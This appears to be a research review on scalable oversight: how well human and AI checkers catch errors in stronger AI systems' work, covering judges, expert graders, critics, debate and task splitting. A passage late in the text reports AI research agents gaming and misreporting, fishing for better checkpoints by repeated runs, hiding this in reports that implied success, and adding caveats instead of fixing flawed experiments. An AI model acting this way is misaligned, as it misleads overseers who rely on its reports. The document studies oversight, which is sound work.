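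The models differed less as checkers, with average balanced accuracy ranging from 76.6% for the small model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the difference was in error detection, where the small models were about 13 points worse on average. The small models wrongly rejected correct proofs only about 1 point more often.

The instructions could matter more than the choice of model. A prompt requiring a strict step-by-step check lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points because it made the model reject many correct proofs. With other prompts, the models tended to miss errors in two ways. They repeated the flawed argument and agreed with it, or they filled a gap in the proof without noticing it. To catch such gaps, the researchers used one prompt to tell the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

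Naik and colleagues then combined 12 judgements from several such prompts and accepted a proof only if at least eight were favourable. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the leading models. The small model had the mathematical ability to find many of the errors it had been missing, but it didn't use that ability when given only a general request to check the proof.

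Training can improve checking too. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to judge their own solutions made them much better at it, and also better at judging other models' solutions. The models also became more efficient at solving problems, so checking and solving are not entirely separate abilities.

A model that checks better than it solves may still check poorly. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own work. The share of steps they judged correctly was almost always higher than the share they had written correctly. But a model could make the two shares equal by accepting every step, so doing better than that is weak evidence that it can oversee well.

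A checker can also be too weak to be useful. The weak reviewer in Tanveer's experiment could solve almost none of the problems and caught hardly any errors.

### Checkers that make different mistakes

A checker that is no better at the task than the system it checks can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and two checkers that compare their own answers with the model's also get 30 wrong. One checker is closely related to the model and gives the same wrong answer on 25 questions, so it can catch at most 5 of the errors. The other gives the same wrong answer on only 10, so it can catch 20.

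*When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested 21 models from four families on nine tasks. Better solvers were more accurate checkers overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. Checkers accepted more of a solver's errors when the two models' solutions were more similar.

The study measures how much checking helps by comparing the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of all answers that are correct. If 60 of 100 answers are correct and a checker accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones, the share rises from 60% to 82%, a gain of 22 points. This measure assumes that the system can try again after a rejection, which the formula for yes-or-no tasks does not. Checkers from a different model family than the solver helped most by this measure, and models that checked their own answers helped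 least. Better solvers gained no more from checking themselves than weaker ones did.

Training in reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 35 points on average and made them much better at checking other families' answers, but they gained less from checking their own. This may be because they already check their work as they go, so any errors left in their answers are ones they have already missed once. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, compared with 1% to 2% of older models' solutions.

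Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable one language model's answer was according to a second model, using the probabilities the second model assigned to each possible next word. They did not ask the second model for a verdict. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, this measure predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty about its own answer.

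On that test, the size of the second model's lead in accuracy made no clear difference. The best result, an AUC of 0.90, came from two models of the same size but from different families, with accuracies of 56% and 72%. A more accurate second model did help on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without offering answer options. A checker with the same gaps in its knowledge as the first model presumably tends to accept the same wrong answers.

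These results show that a checker need not be much better than the system, but they don't show that it can be worse, because in every pair Gorbett and Jana tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. In one case where the two were almost equally accurate on TriviaQA, the AUC fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

The second model also seemed to have information that it didn't use when asked directly. On MMLU, asking the models whether the answer was correct gave an AUC of only 0.52, while using their word probabilities gave 0.75. A checker that gives a poor verdict may therefore still have the knowledge to give a better one.

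### When a judge can replace true answers

A judge can also help with a system audit. Suppose a company wants to know how often its new model is right, but experts are expensive. It can combine their work with a cheaper judge's:

1. The judge marks a large number of the model's answers.
2. Experts mark a small random sample of answers, and the judge marks the same sample.
3. The company measures how far the judge's score is from the experts' on the sample, and corrects the judge's overall score by that amount.

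*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model being evaluated, even the best correction of those verdicts saves at most half of the expert labels. A company that would have needed 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500, even if the judge marks millions of answers.

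This is because the saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The company still needs at least a fraction 1 − *ρ*² of the labels, and Dorner and colleagues proved that *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5 under this condition. The table applies the formula to a model that is right 90% of the time and three judges that are also right 90% of the time.

| Judge | Acceptance rate | Error detection rate | Labels still needed (of 1,000) |
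|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 1,000 |
| Lenient | 95% | 45% | 824 |
| Strict | 89% | 100% | 556 |

All three judges agree with the experts equally often, but the first saves nothing because it gives the same verdicts to right and wrong answers.

If its scores aren't corrected, a weaker judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, and model B gets those 80 and 15 others right. The judge marks an answer as correct if it matches its own. Model A scores 95 because it matches the judge on the 80 questions and on the 15 that both get wrong. Model B shares only 5 of the judge's mistakes, so it scores 85, even though it got 95 questions right and model A got 85.

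Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings for real models on MMLU and on a test of chatbot responses. When judges only marked answers right or wrong, the savings were usually well under half. The one exception was leading models judging a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used. It also applies to people, such as crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they judge.

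The theorem's condition can fail when a task is much easier to check than to do. For example, someone who checks a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors will judge it correctly almost every time, even if the system rarely finds the right factors. The theorem's limit matters most when checking is about as hard as doing and the judge is no better than the system.

### What carries over to people

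The benefit of an answer key should carry over most directly from models to people. A person who doesn't know the area of a triangle can still see that an answer of 0 differs from the 3 in the key. People probably also find a strong system's errors harder to catch, because they too notice contradictions and bad arithmetic more easily than a missing case.

The correlation between doing and checking is harder to apply because Zhou and colleagues compared models whose abilities varied far more than those of a hospital's radiologists would. If people's checking improved with ability as slowly as the two models' did on medium problems, a radiologist who was 10 points better at the task would be less than 2 points better at checking. People may well differ from models in this, but a strong correlation across a wide range of ability doesn't mean choosing the best performer from a small group will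 help much.

People may have one advantage over models as checkers: they learn differently, so their mistakes may overlap less with an AI system's than another model's would. But people don't always use what they know. In the face-matching experiment, they failed to correct some errors they could have avoided on their own, much as the small models failed to use their mathematical ability until they were given a better prompt. People also tire and run short of time, which these experiments don't test.

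None of the experiments tested a task like predicting sex from a retinal image. The closest were the hard mathematics problems, where checkers that usually failed to find the answer could still reach a balanced accuracy of about 65%. However, those checkers could reject a written solution for a contradiction or an arithmetic mistake, while the ophthalmologist sees only the predicted sex and has no reasoning to check.

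## What expert graders catch and miss in text, code and research

Unlike the ophthalmologist, professionals who grade an AI system's written work can usually read the reasoning, run the code or look up a source, and most of them could have done similar work themselves. If being able to do a task were enough to check an AI's work on it, they would catch most of the errors.

### Errors that researchers planted or already knew about

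To measure how many errors an expert catches, researchers need work whose errors they already know. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of such work, with flawed solutions obtained in different ways.

| Material | Source of the flaws | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4's own wrong answers, mostly to questions chosen because it got them wrong | Two clinicians and the exam's answer key |
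| Programming problems | GPT-4 put a subtle bug into the code, then failed to find it when asked | Test cases and two programmers |
| Law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language with a strict grammar) | Older OpenAI models argued for both answers to each question | Two or three experts, sentence by sentence |
| Difficult science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them | The same experts |
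| Mathematics and science theorems | GPT-4 changed a step in an expert's solution | The researchers |

For the first three collections, the researchers could compare experts with five models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the model with the best balanced accuracy on each kind of material.

| Material | Experts: acceptance rate | Experts: error detection rate | Best model: acceptance rate | Best model: error detection rate |
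|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 92% | 44% | 100% | 78% |
| Code | 99% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Sentences on law | 96% | 82% | 92% | 86% |
| Sentences on surgery | 92% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Sentences on Lojban | 99% | 87% | 70% | 92% |

The experts caught most of the errors in everything except the medical answers. But the sentence figures overstate how well both sides did, because Recchia and colleagues left out the sentences on which their original experts disagreed, about one in five. The programmers also had an unusually good way to check. Anyone who called a program wrong had to prove it by supplying an input on which it failed.

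The models were clearly better than the experts only on the medical answers. On Lojban, the best model caught slightly more errors than the expert but rejected 30% of the correct sentences.

The medical questions were hard for the clinicians too. Those who annotated the collection chose the official answer to only 51% to 59% of the five-option questions, even though they could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each. The 44% comes from other clinicians, but they probably found the questions just as hard, so this result fits the claim that people are bad at checking work they are bad at doing.

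The test is imperfect, though, because the annotators were reading GPT-4's answer while they worked out their own. One of them, who did all 319 questions, agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the first 149, although GPT-4 was right on only about 20% of the collection according to the answer key. After the researchers told the clinicians how badly the model did on these questions, this clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 58%, and agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. The nine clinicians who shared the second set of annotations did not change noticeably. Some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because most of these nine practised in Britain and the key came from an American exam.

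Graders find it easier to notice that an answer is wrong than to say what is wrong with it. The clinicians described the annotated error in 34% of the flawed medical answers, while the best model did so in 66%. In law, the expert described the same error as the annotators in 59% of the flawed sentences, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 82%. However, a Claude model judged which descriptions matched, and it may have favoured descriptions written in its own style. A grader who rejects a bad answer for the wrong reason still keeps it from being accepted, but her comments won't help anyone correct it.

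Reviewers of scientific papers usually have no failing input to look for, and they miss much more. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) studied 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers about medical trials. The reviewers reported an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, although some had received training in between.

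One journal's reviewers of medical research missed about two-thirds of the major errors in the papers they read, or didn't think them worth reporting. Stopping after finding one flaw serious enough to reject a paper can't explain most of these omissions, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. If a company's experts catch a third of the errors in an AI-written report, they may be doing no worse than reviewers do with papers written by people.

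### Scoring surgery without being able to operate

People who can't do a task can sometimes grade it much as experts do. Chen, White and colleagues (2014), in *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills*, showed 10 experienced surgeons and 501 online workers a video of someone stitching with a surgical robot. Everyone gave the performer up to five points each for judging depth, using both hands together and working efficiently, on a scale that described poor, middling and good performance. The surgeons' average was 12.1 out of 15 and the online workers' was 12.2.

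This agreement on a single video proves little, since people who gave every performance about 12 would have matched the surgeons too. Ghani, Miller and colleagues (2016) ran a better test in *Measuring to Improve*, using 76 clips of prostate operations by 12 practising surgeons. Lay raters' scores had a correlation of 0.78 with those from fellow surgeons, and the two groups largely agreed on the order of the weaker surgeons. But the lay raters did not recognise how much worse the weaker surgeons were. Their scores ranged only from 19.2 to 20.9, while those from fellow surgeons ranged from 15.8 to 21.7.

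Each clip's lay score was also an average over dozens of people, which cancels out many individual mistakes, so one lay rater would be much less reliable.

The raters judged only how well the hands moved, not whether the patient needed the operation, whether the surgeon was cutting the right tissue, or what to do about unexpected bleeding. The first experiment used a practice exercise rather than a real patient. Someone who has never held a scalpel can see a clumsy movement but would probably miss a smooth cut through the wrong structure. These experiments are therefore good evidence that people can judge some aspects of work they can't do, but not that they could supervise an operation.

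### Professionals judging work like their own

Most professional work has no planted errors, so researchers often ask experts which of two pieces they prefer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a test developed at OpenAI, used this method for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Graders from the relevant occupation saw the client's request, any attached files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI and some by an experienced professional.

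The graders belonged to a group that could roughly match the AI. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Yet graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. Other experts then reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They considered GPT-5's work better in 23% of their ratings, bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and usable but weaker in most of the rest.

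AI judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one that agreed with the graders 66% of the time, and in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a judge made by Google agreed with experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%).

None of these figures measures how often graders catch errors. Two accountants can agree that they prefer the clearer spreadsheet when neither has noticed that a formula leaves out a month of costs. They can also disagree without either missing an error, because one cares more about layout and the other about detail.

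In OpenAI's *HealthBench*, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to improve AI answers to health questions. They scored all the answers against criteria that physicians had written, such as whether the answer tells the user to seek emergency care. Physicians improved the answers of OpenAI's 2024 models but, on average, did not improve those of its April 2025 models. Physicians who wrote their own answers without AI scored lower than the models.

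By this measure, the physicians could no longer match the AI's work and no longer improved it, as the claim predicts. But the measure is narrow. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets, so a physician who writes three careful sentences can miss points for things she left out on purpose. Physicians can also make real corrections even when the average gain is zero.

### Code that passes its tests

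The maintainers of a software project decide which code changes to accept, and they can usually write such changes themselves. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers whether they would accept code written by AI agents between mid-2024 and late 2025. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests.

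Maintainers also sometimes reject good work, so the researchers mixed in human programmers' changes that were known to be good, LeadDev reports. Suppose the maintainers accept 70 of 100 such human changes and 35 of 100 AI changes that passed the tests. The AI's acceptance rate is then 35%, which is half the rate for good human work. METR's estimate of one half already includes an adjustment of this kind. The agents might have done better if they could have revised their code after a maintainer's comments, as a human programmer would.

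The maintainers objected to code that had passed automated tests, so their judgement added something to the tests. OpenAI points out that tests may also be too strict and reject valid solutions, because programmers often write them to confirm one particular change.

Nobody knows how many of the maintainers' objections were right. To find out, someone would have to merge the changes and count the problems that followed. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read. That is a sensible reason if she has to look after the code for years, but it isn't the same as finding a bug.

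Suspicion of AI can also be mistaken for skill at checking, since more suspicious reviewers catch more errors. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), code reviewers said how willing they were to accept a change without asking for an explanation if it had passed the automated checks. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 reviewers were less willing when an AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. The survey found no evidence that more experienced reviewers differed in this.

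### Papers written by AI agents

An AI-written research paper combines most of these difficulties, because it may contain wrong code, weak arguments and a question not worth asking. Ordinary peer review is a poor way to grade such papers. The two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on most decisions, but each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore used graders who knew the question unusually well. The team gave an AI agent only the research questions from two papers that had not yet been published. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is used to. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computers for experiments. For each question, a researcher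 who had worked on the original paper as an author then helped grade the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had drawn conclusions that the experiments didn't support. In one paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting unusual data from a model's internal workings and concluded that none could help. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". He also recognised that the paper added little to two earlier ones.

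These graders had worked on the same questions for months, so they had clearly done the task. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The experiment included two bad papers and no good ones, so it can't show how often they would accept good work.

In the agents' own reviews, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing the experiments. One outside AI reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts.

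The human graders' advantage therefore lay more in judging which faults mattered than in finding them. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewer recognises bad papers or rejects everything, because it was never given a good one. Papers that only AI reviewers have graded are even harder to judge. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated five agent-written papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but nobody had compared those reviewers' standards with human decisions.

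A grader may also lack information that expertise can't replace. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Both models wrote reports that implied success, though GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

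The models had repeated almost identical training runs and used the best results. Suppose a method has no effect, and chance moves its score by about one point each run. Someone who runs it ten times and reports only the best score would show a gain of about 1.5 points on average. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

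Even a reviewer who could have invented the method herself would not find this problem in the report, because the reported score was real. The researchers found the problem in the records of the models' actions. The reports also presented borrowed ideas as new, which an expert in the field could recognise from the text alone. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

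### What a grader needs besides ability at the task

Careful grading takes longer than the examples of football matches and smartphones suggest. The GDPval tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes, and grading an AI's attempt took 109 minutes, about a quarter as long. A professional who reviews the AI's attempt first, then does the task herself if the attempt isn't good enough, can lose time. With GPT-4o, whose work was better than the human version only 12.5% of the time, this would take about 463 minutes (109 + 0.875 × 404). With GPT-5, at 39%, it would take about 360 minutes. These estimates assume that she spots every inadequate attempt.

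People under time pressure may not check AI work at all, in which case their skill makes no difference. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers about 33,600 changes that AI agents proposed to popular software projects, and 61% of them had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. This seems to be changing. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of projects that merged all of their AI-written changes without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, but projects still merged AI-written changes faster than human ones in every month of that period.

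Errors also have to be visible in what the grader reads. In part of *FindTheFlaws*, programmers looked for mistakes in written arguments about whether a piece of code worked. Two programmers pointed to the same mistake about 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong conclusion, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. The best model did no better. These figures measure agreement between two people, so some of the difference may come from arguments that contain several mistakes. Still, a reader who knows the conclusion is wrong can infer that the argument contains a mistake, and she lacks that clue when the conclusion is right.

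A list of criteria can show graders what to look for, as the surgical scale did, but they may still disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed almost 61,000 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI's answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, compared with about 35% expected if two physicians had marked criteria as met at random 77% of the time, the actual overall rate.

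Choosing different physicians would probably not have increased agreement much. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Physicians judging within their own specialty were no more likely to agree, but this is a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded. These results also don't show that all the physicians were equally accurate, because there was no independent record of the right verdicts.

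Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. When the user's question was ambiguous or left out important details, the odds that physicians would disagree were about two and a half times as high. They disagreed no more than usual when the details were there but medicine had no settled answer. Giving graders the full details of a case may therefore help them agree, but it would remove only a small part of the disagreement, because missing information explained about 3% of the variation. Most of the rest depended on the particular case in ways that Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict.

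## Helping people check work beyond their own ability

Besides supplying missing details of a case, an AI system can help a checker by pointing out a flaw, arguing against the answer, or breaking the question into smaller ones. If such help works well enough, people could check work they couldn't have done themselves, and their own ability at the task would matter much less. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that well-designed help should let a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, but that people who receive a persuasive answer may simply defer to it every time.

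### Non-specialists scored against specialists

To test such help, researchers need people who are out of their depth, and they also need to know the right answers. Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic described a design for this in 2022, based on an earlier proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

1. Researchers choose a task that specialists can do, and an AI system that knows more about it than most people but often gets it wrong.
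2. Non-specialists use the system to reach answers they trust, with no help from specialists.
3. Specialists, or an answer key, show how often the non-specialists were right.

The design is called *sandwiching* because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-specialists and that of the specialists. The non-specialists stand in for everyone in a future where AI outperforms the best specialists.

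Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in which people could chat with an AI assistant. One task was MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The other was answering questions about a 5,000-word story within five minutes, which isn't enough time to read it all.

| | MMLU | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
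| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Specialists, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These results come from only four people per task. Each task originally had five, but the researchers excluded one person from each who scored very well alone (84% and 89%), because the design requires people who lack the skill. Excluding them makes it harder to see when the AI's help is useless. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers would not.

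People working with the AI did clearly better than either did alone, but they may not have checked much of its work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reexamined the conversations and found that on MMLU, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest.

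A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could raise scores. Suppose someone knows the answers to 43 of 100 four-option questions. If she guesses on the other 57, she will get about 57 right in total. If she instead takes the AI's answers to those 57, and the AI is right on 57% of them (its score with a plain prompt), she will get about 76 right in total. People with the AI scored almost exactly that, and she would have reached it without catching a single error. The strategy also stops working once the AI knows everything she knows.

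The story questions are different because people could check some of the AI's claims. They asked the AI to quote the passage that contained the answer as evidence, then searched the story for the quotation.

### A critic that points out flaws

An AI critic reads an answer and lists what seems to be wrong with it, so the person only has to judge each point. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw such a list.

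In the best-known experiment, described in McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece. A model called CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than the reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist.

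Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were more complete than reviews by contractors working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. According to OpenAI, other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

The assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. People using a critic therefore still need to recognise when a reported flaw isn't real. If they trust the critic to find everything, they will also miss the flaws it misses, as the radiologists did with cancers the AI hadn't marked.

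These contractors could at least read the code. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested 32 graduates on hard mathematics and English exam questions that AI answered much better than they did. The graduates answered some questions alone, some after reading two answers by an AI, and some after also reading two critiques in which the AI compared those answers.

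| | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| AI alone | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| People who read two AI answers | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| People who also read two AI critiques | 70.3% | 64.1% |

The graduates did far better with the AI's answers, but they could have achieved most of that gain by copying them. Judging by the percentages, there were 64 questions per subject, so adding the critiques led to one more right answer in mathematics and two fewer in English. Wen and colleagues also left out questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, its two answers would often have disagreed, so a reader could tell that at least one was wrong. Readers can't detect an error this way when the AI makes the same mistake every time.

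People who can already do a task may gain nothing from AI help. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Hammar and Jansson (2026) assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results and find errors in the code behind them. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams that left most of the work to it, but no better than teams that worked without it.

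### Two AIs that argue before a judge

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. For example, they might disagree about whether a 300-page contract lets a tenant sublet a flat. One cites clause 14, which forbids subletting, and the other cites an amendment that deletes clause 14. The person now has to read two passages instead of 300 pages.

This works if a false answer is harder to defend than to refute, and if the judge can tell when one side has refuted the other. A judge who can't understand the amendment has to go by which side sounds more convincing.

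Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about it were true. Each person gave an answer, questioned either two debaters or a single AI adviser over three rounds, and answered again. The researchers assigned the adviser a side to argue, which was correct about half the time.

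| Judges | Before and after a debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage over the adviser was clear for people with mainstream views, but for the sceptics it could be due to chance.

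*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model and less familiar subjects. The 507 participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. One group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Another group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% after hearing from a single adviser.

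The first group's gain looks large partly because the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, that group had 92 people and the other had 80, so the 9-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, participants read debates and then discussed them in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate, but the rise was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The discussion didn't improve accuracy further.

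Carro and colleagues describe the results of earlier debate experiments as mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

### The baseline that a method has to beat

A single adviser is a weak baseline if researchers make it argue for the wrong answer half the time. In practice, an AI system normally gives the answer it rates as most likely, which on many tasks is usually right. Rahman and colleagues' results for the single adviser show how much this matters. The table gives the share of judges whose final answer was right.

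| | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's first answer was right | 89.6% | 49.3% |
| Judge's first answer was wrong | 74.7% | 18.9% |

Judges whose first answer was wrong usually corrected it if the adviser disagreed with them, but rarely if it agreed. Across both rows, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 80% of the time, they would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 70.1% with debate. With an adviser that was right slightly more than 70% of the time, they would do as well as they did with debate. Judges who knew that the adviser was usually right would probably follow it more often and do even better.

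Recchia and colleagues therefore used an AI that was usually right. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, with two possible answers per question. When the researchers asked the AI beforehand, it answered three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew it was right most of the time. Everyone could question the AI freely, but half first read its arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

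| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before using the AI | 55% |
| People who questioned the AI | 69% |
| People who read both arguments, then questioned the AI | 73% |
| AI alone | 75% |

Neither group beat the AI. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but it made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. This helps oversight, because those are the questions that need checking.

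Across both groups, people correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong, an error detection rate of 38%. Their overall score implies that they accepted about 82% of its right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but checking improves a system that is 75% accurate only if that ratio is above three.

Even the 38% is too high as a measure of how well people checked. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. They would find fewer contradictions in a system that makes consistent mistakes.

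Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare every method with plain consultation, in which the AI gives its own answer and the reasons for it. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model of the time in which a method had beaten plain consultation.

### Splitting a task into parts

Someone who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge parts of it. In one question, Recchia and colleagues asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. A person who knows no Lojban can look up both words and find that the first means "cry" and the second "scream".

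In their second experiment, they tested whether an AI could find such parts for people. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons, which led to the right answer 75% of the time. Half also received a list of smaller questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The lists did not help. People who received them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who did not. Ten people who did their research without any AI also averaged 73%, and two of them got almost 90%, better than all 106 of the others. The lists may have been too poor to test the idea properly, because experts thought only about 40% of the smaller questions would lead to useful research.

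The freelancers also recorded their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and after their research. On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what you already believe.

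They suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any of the AI's claims. A wrong answer can come with many true claims. In the Lojban example, one question on GPT-4's list was whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". They do, but both translations open with those words, so confirming this doesn't support either one over the other. To use the parts of an argument well, a checker has to know which ones the answer depends on.

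Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared splitting with other kinds of help. Their AI fact-checker divided a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict on each claim. Separate groups of about 70 people saw different parts of this output and judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

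| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts, as in a debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy. The reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. People who saw the quotations had to reach their own verdict, and could do so even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from the same quotations.

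These people judged this set of sentences better than the AI did, so they were not working beyond their ability. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, the quotations no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full output with its confidence score made them less accurate than they were on their own. The best kind of help therefore depends on how well people can already do the task.

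### Parts that are still matters of judgement

Other tasks may not break down into small questions that can be settled as conclusively as the meaning of a Lojban word. Bowkis and colleagues consider how people could decide whether a new AI model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Part of that task might be to judge how much people can learn about the new model from an experiment on a different model that was deliberately trained to have a flaw. Even experts may disagree about a question like this, whereas methods that split tasks generally assume that a person can give a clear and correct answer to each part.

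They concede that splitting can still help, provided each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They say it is an open question how often this holds in alignment research.

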